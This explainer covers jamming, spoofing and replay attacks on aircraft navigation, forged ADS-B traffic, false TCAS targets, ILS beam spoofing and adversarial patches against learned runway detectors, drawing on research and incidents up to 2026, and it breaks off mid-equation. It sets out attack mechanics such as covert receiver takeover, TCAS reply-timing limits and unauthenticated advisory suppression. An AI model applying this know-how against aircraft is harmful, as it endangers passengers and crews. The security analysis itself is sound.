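# Jamming, spoofing and adversarial attacks on aircraft navigation and perception

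## How aircraft know where they are, and how the signals can be falsified

Jamming, spoofing and adversarial attacks give an aircraft's equipment wrong information about the world outside, or none at all. Airliners work out their position, their height and the position of nearby traffic largely from radio signals, and most of those signals carry no proof of who sent them. Jamming drowns out a signal with noise, while spoofing replaces it with a fake one. Some newer equipment uses software trained to recognise runways or other aircraft in camera images, and an adversarial attack tries to mislead that software with a specially made pattern.

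Specialists knew about the weakness in satellite navigation for years before it caused airlines much trouble. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), written by a group of 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials, dates the first severe effects of spoofing on civil aviation to September 2023, over northern Iraq. The group attributed almost all of the spoofing to military units in or near war zones trying to stop drones, missiles or ships. It found no case of a direct attack on a civil aircraft; airliners were affected because they were within range.

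### Position and time from signal delays

A global navigation satellite system (GNSS) is a fleet of satellites that broadcast timing signals. The United States runs GPS, Russia GLONASS, Europe Galileo and China BeiDou. Pilots tend to call them all "GPS", and GPS itself matters most in aviation.

Each GPS satellite orbits about 20,200 km up and repeats a code of 1,023 binary "chips" every millisecond. The receiver stores a copy of every satellite's code and shifts it in time until it lines up with the incoming one. The size of that shift, together with time stamps in the signal, gives the delay between transmission and arrival. Radio waves travel about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so timing the code to within a few nanoseconds gives the distance to within a few metres. Each satellite also sends the details of its orbit (the ephemeris) and corrections to its clock, at 50 bits a second, so the receiver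 can calculate the satellite's position as well as its distance.

The complication is the receiver's own clock. Satellites carry atomic clocks and the receiver typically has a quartz one. If that clock is wrong by a microsecond, every satellite appears 300 metres too near or too far. Engineers get around this by treating the clock error as one more unknown. For a satellite at (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the measured distance, or "pseudorange", is

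ρᵢ = √((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·b

where (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, c is the speed of light and b is the receiver's clock error. There are four unknowns, so four satellites are enough for a solution. (Real receivers also correct for delays in the atmosphere, and use more satellites when more are in view.) Since b comes out of the same calculation, the receiver gets accurate time as a by-product, and the aircraft's clock and some of its data links run on it. The Doppler shift of the signals gives its speed.

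All of this assumes that the signals came from the satellites. *IS GPS 200N*, the US government's 2022 specification of the main GPS signals, sets out the civil code in full so that any manufacturer can build a receiver. It also provides for a protected code for military users, the Y-code, which replaces one of the open codes when the operators switch on the anti-spoofing mode. Civil GPS signals are neither encrypted nor authenticated, and most devices "blindly trust" what they receive, as Christina Clausnitzer of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained in a briefing recorded in the FAA minutes *GPS Interference*.

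Aviation receivers run one check, receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A fifth satellite gives the receiver more equations than unknowns, so an error from one satellite makes the equations inconsistent. A sixth lets the receiver identify the faulty satellite and exclude it. Engineers designed RAIM to detect one failed satellite while the others work correctly. If every signal is counterfeit and all of them fit the same false position, RAIM detects no fault.

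### The other equipment on board

An inertial reference system consists of gyroscopes and accelerometers. The crew starts it from a known position, usually at the gate, and it then estimates the aircraft's position by adding up every turn and acceleration. It needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but small errors also add up and the estimate drifts during the flight. Older, self-contained units take no GNSS data in flight, so spoofing can affect them only if the crew aligns them on the ground with a spoofed position. Newer "hybrid" units, which date from about 2010, use GPS to correct the drift, but they also calculate a separate, purely inertial position that spoofing does not affect.

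The flight management system is the computer that blends the available position sources and steers the aircraft along its route. Besides satellites and inertial data, it can use two older types of ground beacon. With DME (distance measuring equipment), the aircraft sends pulses, the station replies, and the delay gives the distance. A VOR station gives the aircraft's bearing from the station. Traditional flight management systems use sources in a fixed order of preference: GPS, pairs of DME stations, VOR with DME, inertial data, and finally dead reckoning from speed, heading and time. More recent ones pick the source with the best reported accuracy. OPSGROUP noted that a spoofed receiver can report high integrity while giving a false position, which then passes to every system that uses it.

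A radio altimeter is a small radar that points downwards and measures height from the time its echo takes to return. It doesn't use GNSS data. The basic terrain warning system (GPWS) uses the radio altimeter, the position of the flaps and landing gear, and the aircraft's position relative to the landing beam, so GNSS spoofing doesn't affect it. However, it can't detect terrain ahead, so it gives little warning of a steep mountainside. The enhanced form (EGPWS; the general name for such equipment is TAWS) detects terrain ahead by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored database of terrain, obstacles and runways. It relies on GPS for altitude, and usually for position as well, so it can be badly wrong when GPS is wrong.

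The instrument landing system (ILS) guides an aircraft down to a runway in cloud or darkness using two radio beams from the airport, without satellites. The localizer, transmitted from the far end of the runway, gives left-right guidance, and the glide slope gives the descent angle, normally 3 degrees. Each beam carries two audio tones whose relative strength changes across it, and the receiver on board compares them to find how far the aircraft is from the centre. According to the FAA's *Chapter 1. Air Navigation*, part of the agency's manual for pilots, a localizer transmits a Morse code identifier made up of the letter I followed by three more letters. Pilots can use it to confirm that the radio is on the right channel, but not to verify who is transmitting.

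Aircraft use ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) to report their identity, position and speed by radio to any receiver in range. Controllers use these reports to keep aircraft apart, and hobbyists with cheap receivers use them to track flights. The position comes mainly from GNSS, so an aircraft whose GNSS signal is spoofed can broadcast a false position even when its ADS-B equipment is working correctly. Someone on the ground can also broadcast reports for an aircraft that doesn't exist, which is a separate problem.

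TCAS, the airliner collision-avoidance system, interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, calculates each one's distance from the delay of the reply, and reads its altitude from the reply's contents. If two aircraft are closing dangerously, it instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The basic measurement doesn't need satellites. Even so, *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists loss of TCAS among the possible consequences of interference. Interference can affect TCAS indirectly, for example, in some later versions that track more distant aircraft through their ADS-B reports to reduce the number of interrogations.

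### Jamming, spoofing and replay

The *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), from the RNT Foundation, a navigation-resilience charity, excerpts a 2026 guide for pilots that contains the FAA's current definitions of jamming and spoofing. Jamming means emissions that do not mimic GNSS signals but stop a receiver from acquiring and tracking them. Spoofing means emissions that resemble GNSS signals, so a receiver may track them alongside or instead of the real ones. "Interference" usually covers both, as well as accidental disruption of the same signals, which can come from a faulty television transmitter, for example.

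Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing because the position disappears. With spoofing, the display may show a normal-looking position and a plausible altitude, with no warning light. The two often go together. Noise makes the receiver lose the satellites, and when it searches for them again, the counterfeit signals are the strongest it finds. If spoofing fully captures the receiver and goes undetected, it gives misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last. Garmin's avionics manual page *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026) warns that partial capture looks much like jamming. A pilot's report of "jamming" is therefore weak evidence of what the transmitter was sending.

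Replay is a form of spoofing in which someone receives genuine satellite signals at one place and retransmits them, either at once or from a recording. Each signal travels from its satellite to the replayer's antenna, and then all of them undergo the same extra delay before reaching the aircraft. In the pseudorange equation, a delay common to every satellite looks exactly like a clock error, so the calculation puts it into b. The aircraft's receiver therefore computes the position of the replayer's antenna instead of its own, with a time that is slightly late, or very late if the signals come from an old recording. Because the data in the signals is authentic, a cryptographic signature on the data would not by itself reveal the replay.

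Aircraft can receive misleading GPS signals by accident. Maintenance crews use devices called re-radiators to bring GPS signals into hangars for testing aircraft. The FAA warns that faulty or badly installed re-radiators have disrupted aviation receivers, and that cockpit displays have shown wrong positions without a warning flag. RAIM is only partially effective against this interference, and an air traffic controller who notices an aircraft in an unexpected place may be the only person able to spot the error.

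Reports of spoofing are easy to misread because they involve three places. OPSGROUP uses "spoofing location" for the area where aircraft pick up the false signals, "spoofed-to position" for the false coordinates they receive, and "spoofing transmission source" for the site of the equipment. In mid-2024, for example, aircraft over south-eastern Romania mostly received coordinates near Simferopol airport in Crimea. Russian forces had put one transmitter in the Black Sea region on a disused oil rig at sea, and spoofing in the area fell markedly after Ukraine destroyed the rig that August. The operator chooses the false position and can change it. Aircraft spoofed around Cyprus mostly appeared to be at Beirut until late August 2024, when the false position changed to Amman.

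### Signal power and the radio horizon

Engineers often state radio power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, where every increase of 10 dB multiplies the power by ten. The GPS specification guarantees a minimum of −128.5 dBm for the main civil signal near the ground, which is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ watts.

Now take a jammer that radiates 10 watts (40 dBm) equally in all directions, 300 km from an aircraft. The formula for the loss over that distance, in empty space and between antennas with no gain, comes from the International Telecommunication Union, in the ITU's *Calculation of free-space attenuation* (2024):

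L = 32.4 + 20 log₁₀(frequency in MHz) + 20 log₁₀(distance in km)

At the GPS frequency of 1,575.42 MHz, this gives 32.4 + 63.9 + 49.5, or about 146 dB. The jammer's signal therefore arrives at 40 − 146 = −106 dBm. That is about 23 dB, or nearly 200 times, stronger than GPS, from a transmitter with the power of a small LED bulb. The difference is mostly because the satellite is almost 70 times further away than the jammer, and received power falls with the square of distance.

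This jammer would not necessarily blank out every receiver within 300 km. GPS signals are already weaker than the electrical noise in the receiver, which recovers them by matching their 1,023-chip code. RF Essentials' glossary entry *Receiver Sensitivity* gives the noise as −111 dBm and the gain from code matching as 30 dB. At −106 dBm, the jammer's signal is only about 5 dB above that noise, and it cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by roughly 6 dB if all its power falls within the receiver's band. Some receivers would keep working and others might not. An airliner's GPS antenna also sits on top of the fuselage, where the airframe partly shields it from transmitters below. However, most of the interference comes from large military equipment mounted on trucks or at fixed sites.

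The other half of the explanation is altitude. Signals at these frequencies travel roughly in straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a ground transmitter from anyone far enough away. A standard approximation, given in the telecommunications glossary entry ATIS's *radio horizon range (RHR)*, is

R = 2.23 (√h₁ + √h₂)

with R in nautical miles and the heights of the two antennas in metres. (It treats the Earth as a third larger than it is, to allow for the slight bending of radio waves in the atmosphere.) For a transmitter at ground level and an aircraft at 11,000 metres, R is 2.23 × 104.9, or 234 nautical miles, about 430 km. For a person holding a phone two metres above flat ground it is less than 6 km.

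One transmitter on the ground has a line of sight to every cruising airliner over an area of nearly 600,000 square kilometres, larger than mainland France. An aircraft that flies straight over it at 850 km/h stays within line of sight for about an hour. If a military unit transmits signals to protect a single base from low-flying drones, those signals will also reach airliners over neighbouring countries, even if unintentionally.

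### Learned components

Everything above follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas a learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. To build one that finds runways, developers collect many thousands of images, mark the runway in each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs match the marks. The finished network usually does well on images that resemble its training data, but it is hard to tell from those numbers which features of an image it depends on. Similar networks can detect other aircraft in a camera's view, which makes them candidates for detect-and-avoid, the functions that let an uncrewed aircraft find other traffic and keep clear of it.

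An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a learned component give a wrong output. The alteration may be a change to an image's pixels that is too faint for a person to notice, which the attacker finds by searching for the changes that most disturb the network's output. To change pixels directly, the attacker needs access to the image somewhere between the camera and the network. An adversarial patch avoids that requirement because it is a printed, painted or projected pattern placed in the scene itself, for example on the ground beside a runway. The camera is working properly and records the pattern accurately. A person looking at the image would see a runway with some odd markings nearby, while the network might put the runway in the wrong place or miss it altogether.

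## Early warnings and spoofing demonstrations, 2001 to 2016

In the late 1990s the United States planned to make GPS its only radio-navigation system by 2010 and phase out the ground beacons. In 1997 a presidential commission asked for a study of the risks before that decision became final, and the Department of Transportation assigned it to its Volpe Center. The department released the study, *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001), on 10 September 2001. Security concerns had delayed publication for many months, according to Aviation Today's *How Vulnerable Is GPS* (2001).

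Its main conclusion was that GPS could not be the sole source of position or time for critical uses. This contradicted a Johns Hopkins University study, funded by the FAA in 1998, which had found that GPS and its correction systems could be the only navigation equipment on an aircraft. The Volpe Center accepted most of the technical findings but thought a sudden outage over a populated area too serious to risk. It also cited tests in which jamming had made receivers give wrong positions instead of none. In one laboratory test, a certified aviation receiver drifted 1,000 feet off before it lost the signal and raised a flag. Ten seconds later, still under jamming, the flag cleared and the receiver gave positions 2,000 feet wrong for about twenty seconds. (That is within tolerance for cruising flight, but it would be dangerous near a runway.)

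The report had much less evidence on spoofing than on jamming, and it found hardly any public test results on how commercial receivers respond to counterfeit signals. It called spoofing harder than jamming and less likely, since a spoofer often targets a single user. However, the Volpe Center had studied vulnerabilities, not threats, so "less likely" was a judgement rather than an estimate. The report listed six possible defences, including cryptographic authentication, but none was on the market.

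The recommendations were to keep backups, train crews to recognise a failing GPS signal, encourage users to report outages, and work with the military on anti-spoofing technology for civil use. Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta accepted all of them in March 2002, according to Government Executive's *Transportation pledges to secure Global Positioning System* (2002). The department's plan, reproduced by the rail union BLET, promised a review of the best mix of navigation systems for the next ten years, including a decision on Loran-C, an older long-range system of ground transmitters.

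Receivers changed little. *Assessing the Spoofing Threat* (Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues, 2008) describes an informal survey of four makers of high-quality GPS receivers. All four knew about spoofing, but none had built in even a rudimentary defence. They doubted that the threat was serious and said that any countermeasure would have to be inexpensive.

### How a covert takeover works

The simplest way to spoof a receiver at that time was to broadcast the output of a signal simulator, an instrument that manufacturers use for testing. A researcher quoted in *GPS Spoofing* (Schneier, 2008) had done this at Los Alamos from 4,586 feet (1.4 km) away. But a simulator's signals aren't aligned with the real ones, so the receiver tends to lose its lock, or its clock suddenly jumps, which a simple software check could catch. To find out whether an attacker could avoid the jump, Humphreys and colleagues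 built a device that receives the real signals and generates matching counterfeits.

The method exploits how a receiver tracks a satellite's signal. The receiver slides its stored code past the incoming one, and the match peaks when the two align and falls away within one chip, or about 300 metres, on either side. To stay on the peak, the receiver measures the match slightly early and slightly late and adjusts its timing until the two measurements are equal.

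In a covert takeover, the counterfeit signal starts weak and exactly aligned with the real one, so the receiver detects a single peak. The counterfeit then grows stronger until it dominates the early and late measurements. When the spoofer slightly shifts the counterfeit's timing, the receiver follows the stronger peak away from the real one without losing lock. What remains of the real signal looks much like a reflection off a building.

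The spoofer has to do this for all the satellites consistently. To move the calculated position by a small amount Δx and the clock error by Δb, it changes each pseudorange by

Δρᵢ ≈ uᵢ · Δx + c·Δb

where uᵢ is the direction from satellite i to the receiver. If the false position moves 100 metres east, for example, the signal from a satellite low in the east must seem to have travelled 100 metres less, one low in the west 100 metres more, and one overhead about the same distance as before. All the changes fit one false position, so RAIM detects no fault.

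The difficult part is aligning the counterfeit signals with the real ones at the target's antenna, because the attacker must know where that antenna is and how it is moving. A device placed beside the antenna can use its own position, but a transmitter on the ground cannot do this against a moving aircraft. The false motion also has to be gradual enough to look plausible. Humphreys and colleagues thought that a receiver with a stable clock and good inertial sensors could resist for several hours, though a patient attacker would eventually succeed.

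They ran their first demonstration entirely in software because US rules forbid broadcasting on GPS frequencies. They mixed counterfeit signals into a recording of real ones, fed the mixture to a receiver, and captured one of its channels in about 30 seconds. The hardware cost about $1,500. Wesson, Shepard and Humphreys reported in *Straight Talk on Anti-Spoofing* that, by early 2012, no civil receiver tested in the laboratory had resisted this kind of attack. But the team had done all those tests through cables or in shielded enclosures.

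### Iran's claim and the White Sands test

In December 2011 Iran captured an RQ-170, a CIA surveillance drone, with only minor damage to its undercarriage. An Iranian engineer said in an interview that Iran had jammed the drone's link to its operators, which made it switch to autopilot and head for its base in Afghanistan. He said Iran then spoofed the drone's GPS so that it landed in Iran instead.

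Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, called the claim "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to counterfeit. Some experts suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civil GPS, but whether they had was not public. The damaged undercarriage doesn't settle the matter either, since a drone that lost its link or malfunctioned could also have landed roughly.

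The claim raised the question of whether anyone could take over a drone that used civil GPS. On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the Department of Homeland Security, the Texas team tried it at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. The target was the university's Hornet Mini, an unmodified helicopter drone about five feet long, of a type that police forces use. It hovered about 60 feet above the ground, 620 metres from a spoofer on a hilltop.

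The counterfeit signals captured the drone's receiver immediately. The team then made the receiver report a false drift, and the autopilot compensated by flying the other way. If the spoofer adds an error d to the reported position, an autopilot holding the reported position steady will move the real aircraft by −d. The Hornet Mini took its altitude from an altimeter, not GPS, but its software also used vertical speed from GPS, so a false climb was enough to make it descend. It descended dramatically in the last three runs.

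The team controlled both the spoofer and the drone and had a safety pilot standing by, so the test did not show whether an unsuspecting operator would have noticed anything. The demonstration covered 620 metres, against a hovering drone whose position the team knew, although FlightGlobal reported that Humphreys told a congressional hearing "you can do it from miles away". The drone's maker described the conditions as "ideal" in a statement carried by Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012).

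The team did not achieve precise control either. Shepard and colleagues wrote that crashing a drone with a spoofer is not difficult, but steering it is. Once the autopilot is working from false positions, the attacker has to guide the drone, which requires knowing its true position in real time to within metres and having a good model of how the autopilot will react. In *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014), Kerns, Shepard and colleagues later developed a strategy for steering a moving drone. The strategy was based on a simplified model of the aircraft, so an attacker facing an unfamiliar autopilot would have a harder time.

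### The yacht, and the lack of tests on airliners

In June 2013 the team tested its spoofer on the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65-metre yacht sailing from Monaco to Rhodes. About 30 miles off the Italian coast, two graduate students on the upper deck broadcast faint counterfeit signals towards the ship's two GPS antennas. According to UT Austin, these signals slowly overpowered the real ones. The students then made the yacht appear to drift gently off course, and correcting for this false drift turned it away from its intended course.

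The ship ended up hundreds of yards off course, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*, while the monitors showed nothing unusual and no alarm sounded. The captain and crew had agreed to the test and knew it was coming, but the changes were too subtle for them to detect out of sight of land, as The Maritime Executive's *How to Steal a Ship* reported. Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, pointed out that an attacker can disguise the deception as a slowly changing ocean current, which crews routinely correct for.

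This is stronger evidence than the drone test that people can miss a covert takeover, but weaker evidence about remote attacks, because the spoofer was on board and moved with the antennas, which removed most of the alignment problem.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a crewed aircraft in these years, and little was published about spoofing certified aviation receivers. The Volpe Center knew of military tests in which spoofing had worked on some civil receivers, but had no figures for the errors. The certified receiver with the 2,000-foot error was being jammed, not spoofed. Aviation receivers use the same open civil signal as the drone and the yacht, so there was good reason to think they were vulnerable too. The public demonstrations did not show how an airliner's inertial system, flight management system and crew would handle a false position.

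### Jamming near Seoul and at Newark

Meanwhile, jamming had begun to affect airliners. The 2001 report mentioned a Continental Airlines aircraft that lost GPS over New York state because of accidental jamming, but the first widespread disruption of civil flights came from North Korea. The Korea Herald's *Pyongyang’s GPS disruptions affect over 2,100 planes since 2010* (2016) gave the South Korean transport ministry's counts of affected aircraft as 14 in August 2010, 106 in 2011, 1,016 in 2012 and 1,007 in 2016. The 2012 episode lasted 16 days, from 28 April to 13 May, and averaged more than 60 aircraft a day.

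South Korea described the effects in *The Impact of GNSS Vulnerability and Response Measures* (2012), a paper for the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO. Four aircraft broke off their approaches after ground-proximity warnings, which the paper attributed to errors in the aircraft's position. The warning systems were presumably the enhanced kind, since the basic kind doesn't use GPS. The other reports described interference without any such consequence, so the large totals are a better measure of exposure to interference than of danger.

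In November 2009 engineers at Newark airport in New Jersey installed a ground-based augmentation system, which measures errors in GPS signals at the airport and radios corrections to landing aircraft. Interference appeared within a month. It came from many small jammers in vehicles on the New Jersey Turnpike, and Grabowski's *Personal Privacy Jammers* explains how investigators traced it. The bursts lasted up to a minute and came mostly on weekdays, often around 8 a.m. In March 2010 the investigators set up two receivers 1.7 km apart, and each burst reached one of them 50 to 80 seconds before the other. The source of each burst was therefore weak and moving at motorway speed.

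The best-known case came in August 2012, when a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) agent traced interference to a pickup truck one day after the FAA complained. The driver said he was hiding from his employer's tracking device. The FCC's notice, *Gary P. Bojczak* (2013), proposed a fine of $31,875. He later settled and paid $2,360, with the rest suspended, according to CommLawBlog's *Justice for Jersey Jetway GPS Jammer* (2016).

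The equipment affected in this case was a landing aid still under test, as Inside GNSS's *FCC Fines Operator of GPS Jammer That Affected Newark Airport GBAS* (2013) reported, and it did not receive operational approval until the following month. The driver interrupted engineers' work, but there is no sign that he disrupted a flight. Accounts often make the incident sound more serious than it was. For example, *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from the US government's audit office, GAO, describes interference with a GPS transmission that tracks departing aircraft. Jamming continued after the driver was caught, with about five jammers a day still passing the airport in 2013.

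### Why spoofing still seemed improbable

Regulators and manufacturers had some good reasons to worry less about spoofing. Jammers were cheap and simple, while Shepard and colleagues considered a covert spoofer orders of magnitude harder to build. They estimated that more than 100 university researchers worldwide knew enough to develop one from scratch, but would need a year of dedicated effort. Experts interviewed after the yacht test also knew of no real-life case of spoofing, according to Claims Journal's *University of Texas Researchers Use ‘Spoofing’ to Divert $80M Yacht* (2013).

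Spoofing was likely to become easier, though. Humphreys and colleagues had warned in 2008 that someone might put spoofing software on the internet, after which an attacker would need only the skill to download and run it. Even a crude simulator could confuse a drone without covert alignment.

Protection against these attacks required immediate spending. Authentication meant changing the satellite signals, and Shepard and colleagues found that proposals for it had stalled for lack of funds. South Korea complained in its 2012 paper that aviation bodies treated interference more as a matter of efficiency than of safety. ICAO's security standards, Annex 17, listed seven kinds of unlawful interference with aviation but mentioned neither jamming nor spoofing.

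Another reason the Volpe Center gave for thinking spoofing less likely was that it usually has a single target. But the Center noted in the same report that a spoofer can jam receivers far beyond its intended target, and that civil users could be "innocent bystanders" when armed forces disrupt GPS. The airliners affected by military spoofing since 2023 were such bystanders.

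## Unauthenticated traffic and landing signals, 2012 to 2026

Counterfeit satellite signals give an aircraft a false reading of its own position. The signals aircraft use to find each other and the radio beams that guide them to a runway also carry no proof of origin, so an attacker could falsify them without interfering with GNSS.

### False aircraft in ADS-B

An airliner's ADS-B equipment broadcasts the aircraft's position and velocity about twice a second each, and its identity every five seconds. Each 112-bit message contains a 24-bit address unique to the aircraft, a block of data such as the position and altitude, and a checksum that lets receivers detect transmission errors. The checksum formula is public, so a forger can compute a correct checksum for a fake message.

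*Ghost in the Air(Traffic)* (Costin and Francillon, 2012) pointed out that an ADS-B receiver cannot verify who sent a message, tell whether someone has altered it, or reject a recording of an old one. Pilots can set part of the broadcast as free text, and public records showed some of them sending slogans such as "VOTENOO". Costin and Francillon demonstrated the weakness by sending recorded and forged messages to a hobbyist's receiver. They used a cable so that nothing went on the air, and noted that a real attack would need only the addition of an amplifier and an antenna.

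Schäfer, Lenders and Martinovic (2013), in *Experimental Analysis of Attacks on Next Generation Air Traffic Communication*, made the test more realistic by also connecting the receiver to an outdoor antenna, so that the forgeries appeared among live traffic. Using a radio that cost about $2,000, they created an aircraft that flew between two airports at 400 knots. Only its address, C0FFEE, distinguished it from the other aircraft on the screen. Adding 100 false aircraft at once froze the display software for several minutes, and transmitting plain noise made all the aircraft disappear from the screen.

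They also altered a real aircraft's track while the screen continued to look normal. They jammed the receiver, picked up all the genuine messages with a second receiver, and retransmitted them at higher power, changing only the target's position.

Deleting one aircraft while leaving the rest alone is harder, and the team calculated the limits rather than demonstrating it. The attacker has to read the address in the first part of a message and then corrupt the remainder before it ends. That leaves time for the signals to travel about 20 km further than the direct path from the aircraft to the ground station. If the attacker is on the far side of the station, the aircraft's signal has to pass the station and the jamming has to come back, so the limit is about 10 km. An attacker on the same side as the aircraft can be much further away. (These figures assume equipment that reacts instantly.)

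Both teams used receivers made for enthusiasts, and Schäfer and colleagues considered ADS-B on its own. The experiments therefore show that the protocol accepts forged messages, but they don't show what would happen in a control centre that combines ADS-B with radar. The FAA had concluded in 2010 that using ADS-B did not expose aircraft to any increased risk. Schäfer and colleagues concluded more narrowly that no safety-critical decision should rely on ADS-B alone.

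### Why TCAS is harder to deceive

A forged ADS-B message can state any position. TCAS measures distance for itself, which makes false traffic much harder to create. It listens for the addresses of nearby aircraft and interrogates each one in turn. The other aircraft's transponder waits exactly 128 microseconds and replies, so the distance is

R = (c/2) × (ΔT − 128 μs)

where ΔT is the time between sending the interrogation and receiving the reply. Every microsecond corresponds to 150 metres. TCAS also estimates the bearing, using a direction-finding antenna.

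To make a false aircraft appear right beside the target, an attacker 3 km away must send the reply 20 microseconds early, which leaves 108 microseconds to receive the interrogation, decode it and answer. The timing must also be consistent, because TCAS calculates the closing speed from successive distances. Ordinary radio software is far too slow. One earlier attempt had such a long delay that the false aircraft would have appeared at least 900 km away.

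Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, were the first to attack a certified unit successfully. They put the antennas of a commercial TCAS installation in a shielded cage, fed the unit simulated flight data, and attacked it using an off-the-shelf radio and a desktop computer. Their software sent nearly every reply on time when it had 100 microseconds, but only about 45% when it had 80. It could reliably save 28 microseconds, which gave the attack a range of 4.2 km.

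TCAS issues traffic advisories, which warn pilots about another aircraft, and resolution advisories, which tell them to climb, descend or change their vertical speed. The team simulated an approaching aircraft 25 times, with a median distance error of about 125 metres. Traffic advisories came at around 1,500 metres and resolution advisories at around 800 metres. In another 200 trials, the team placed a stationary false aircraft very close to the target, and the resolution advisory took up to 20 seconds to appear.

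They estimated from these timings an 80% chance of triggering a resolution advisory in an airliner at cruising speed, which covers 4.2 km in about 16 seconds. But the 4.2 km is a straight-line distance, and an airliner cruising at 11 km altitude never comes that close to a transmitter on the ground. The realistic targets are aircraft near airports, which fly more slowly and stay in range for longer, although TCAS gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet. The cage also contained no other traffic, whereas a real attacker would have to pick out the target's interrogations on a busy channel and would need more power. Faster equipment could extend the range, up to a limit of 19 km for an instant reply.

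Pilots have to follow a resolution advisory, and some newer airliners can carry it out automatically. In *Understanding realistic attacks on airborne collision avoidance systems*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2022) simulated attacks on ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS. The attacker triggered an alert in 44% of cases overall and 79% at lower altitudes, and the average change in altitude was 590 feet. Controllers normally keep airliners at least 1,000 feet apart vertically, so a change of that size would use up more than half the minimum separation. The simulation did not test whether an attacker could produce the replies in practice.

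Longo and colleagues also found an attack that needs no precise timing. Ground stations can order TCAS to stop giving resolution advisories, which is useful where aircraft fly close together on parallel approaches. TCAS does not verify who sent the order, and the test unit responded to it immediately every time. The order expires after four minutes unless the sender repeats it. The attack would remove the last protection if a pilot or controller made a mistake, but it would not cause a collision by itself.

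On 21 January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on both flaws, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) II* (CISA, 2025). It stated that no mitigation was available for false aircraft. Operators could fully fix the other flaw by moving to ACAS X or by upgrading the transponder to the newer RTCA DO-181F standard, but Longo and colleagues did not expect ACAS X to enter service until the 2030s.

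CISA called the two attacks "unlikely to be exploited outside of a lab setting" and "not exploitable remotely". By "remotely" it presumably meant over the internet, since it assumed a nearby attacker when scoring their severity.

### The Washington alerts

For about three hours on 1 March 2025, airliners approaching Washington National Airport received automatic instructions to descend, called resolution advisories, to avoid traffic that nobody could see. In *Unknown Target*, Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the alerts from recordings of air traffic radio and 110 messages that the aircraft broadcast automatically during the advisories. Eight crews reported advisories, and three of the aircraft broke off their approaches. The supposed intruder was typically about 370 metres away, and its altitude was 2,300 feet in all but four of the messages. Controllers knew of no traffic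 there.

The best evidence about the source of the alerts is an FAA analysis of the radio spectrum, described in an April 2025 letter by two senior Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025). They wrote that the FAA had traced the alerts to a counter-drone system that the Secret Service had activated at a nearby Defense Department site. According to the letter, the FAA had approved the system with limits on its frequencies, and found that the Secret Service had operated outside those limits without notifying the FAA. They also reported ten resolution advisories in the first week of March, including some on Coast Guard aircraft.

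At a hearing in late March, Senator Ted Cruz had already blamed counter-drone tests by the Secret Service and the Navy in the TCAS band. He said the FAA had warned them against using that band. The acting head of the FAA confirmed this, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. The Secret Service denied testing any drone system that day, according to AirlineGeeks' *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts*. The denial may not contradict the FAA's finding, because the House letter left open whether the system was being tested or used against a suspected drone.

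It is less clear how a counter-drone system could produce a false aircraft. Longo and colleagues argue that a transmitter on the ground was sending replies early. Circles drawn around each aircraft at the distances shown did not meet at one point, as they would have if the intruder had been a fixed object at those distances. A real aircraft moving along with the airliners would have been visible in the prevailing weather. The messages also show that TCAS classed the intruder as having an older type of transponder, which replies after only 3 microseconds. Skipping that delay would save little time, but a transmitter can save more by recognising the interrogation and answering before it ends. In the laboratory, the team used this method to make a false aircraft appear 1.9 km closer than the transmitter.

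I find the steady altitude the most persuasive part of the case, because random noise would be unlikely to repeat the same value for three hours.

It does not show whether the system was imitating an aircraft on purpose. The team estimated that the transmitter's most likely location was about 900 metres from the centre of P-56B, one of Washington's prohibited flying zones. Their calculation assumes a single fixed transmitter that replies early, so it supports that explanation but does not prove it. They do not say who was responsible. CISA had judged false aircraft unlikely outside a laboratory, but they had appeared on a busy approach, apparently because of a government system rather than an attacker.

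### False landing beams

The instrument landing system has a similar but simpler weakness. If a second transmitter sends a beam's two audio tones on the same channel with a different balance between them, the aircraft's receiver measures the combined signal. A strong enough false signal would shift the indicated centreline or glide path, and an autopilot following the beam would steer the aircraft along the shifted path.

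A false signal with a fixed balance would be fairly easy to notice, because it would show the same error however the pilot steered. On a real beam, the indication changes as the aircraft moves left or right. A convincing false signal would have to change with the aircraft's position, which the aircraft broadcasts over ADS-B.

Crews can catch the error by comparing their altitude with the published height at a known point on the approach, checking the beam against satellite or inertial position, or looking for the runway. These checks are weakest in thick fog, when the autopilot may follow the beams almost to the ground. Cryptography offers little help because the guidance is in the relative strength of the tones, and there is no message to sign.

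### Checking where a signal came from

For ADS-B, the most direct defence is to compare a message's arrival times at several ground stations. If dᵢ and dⱼ are the transmitter's distances from two stations, then

c (tᵢ − tⱼ) = dᵢ − dⱼ

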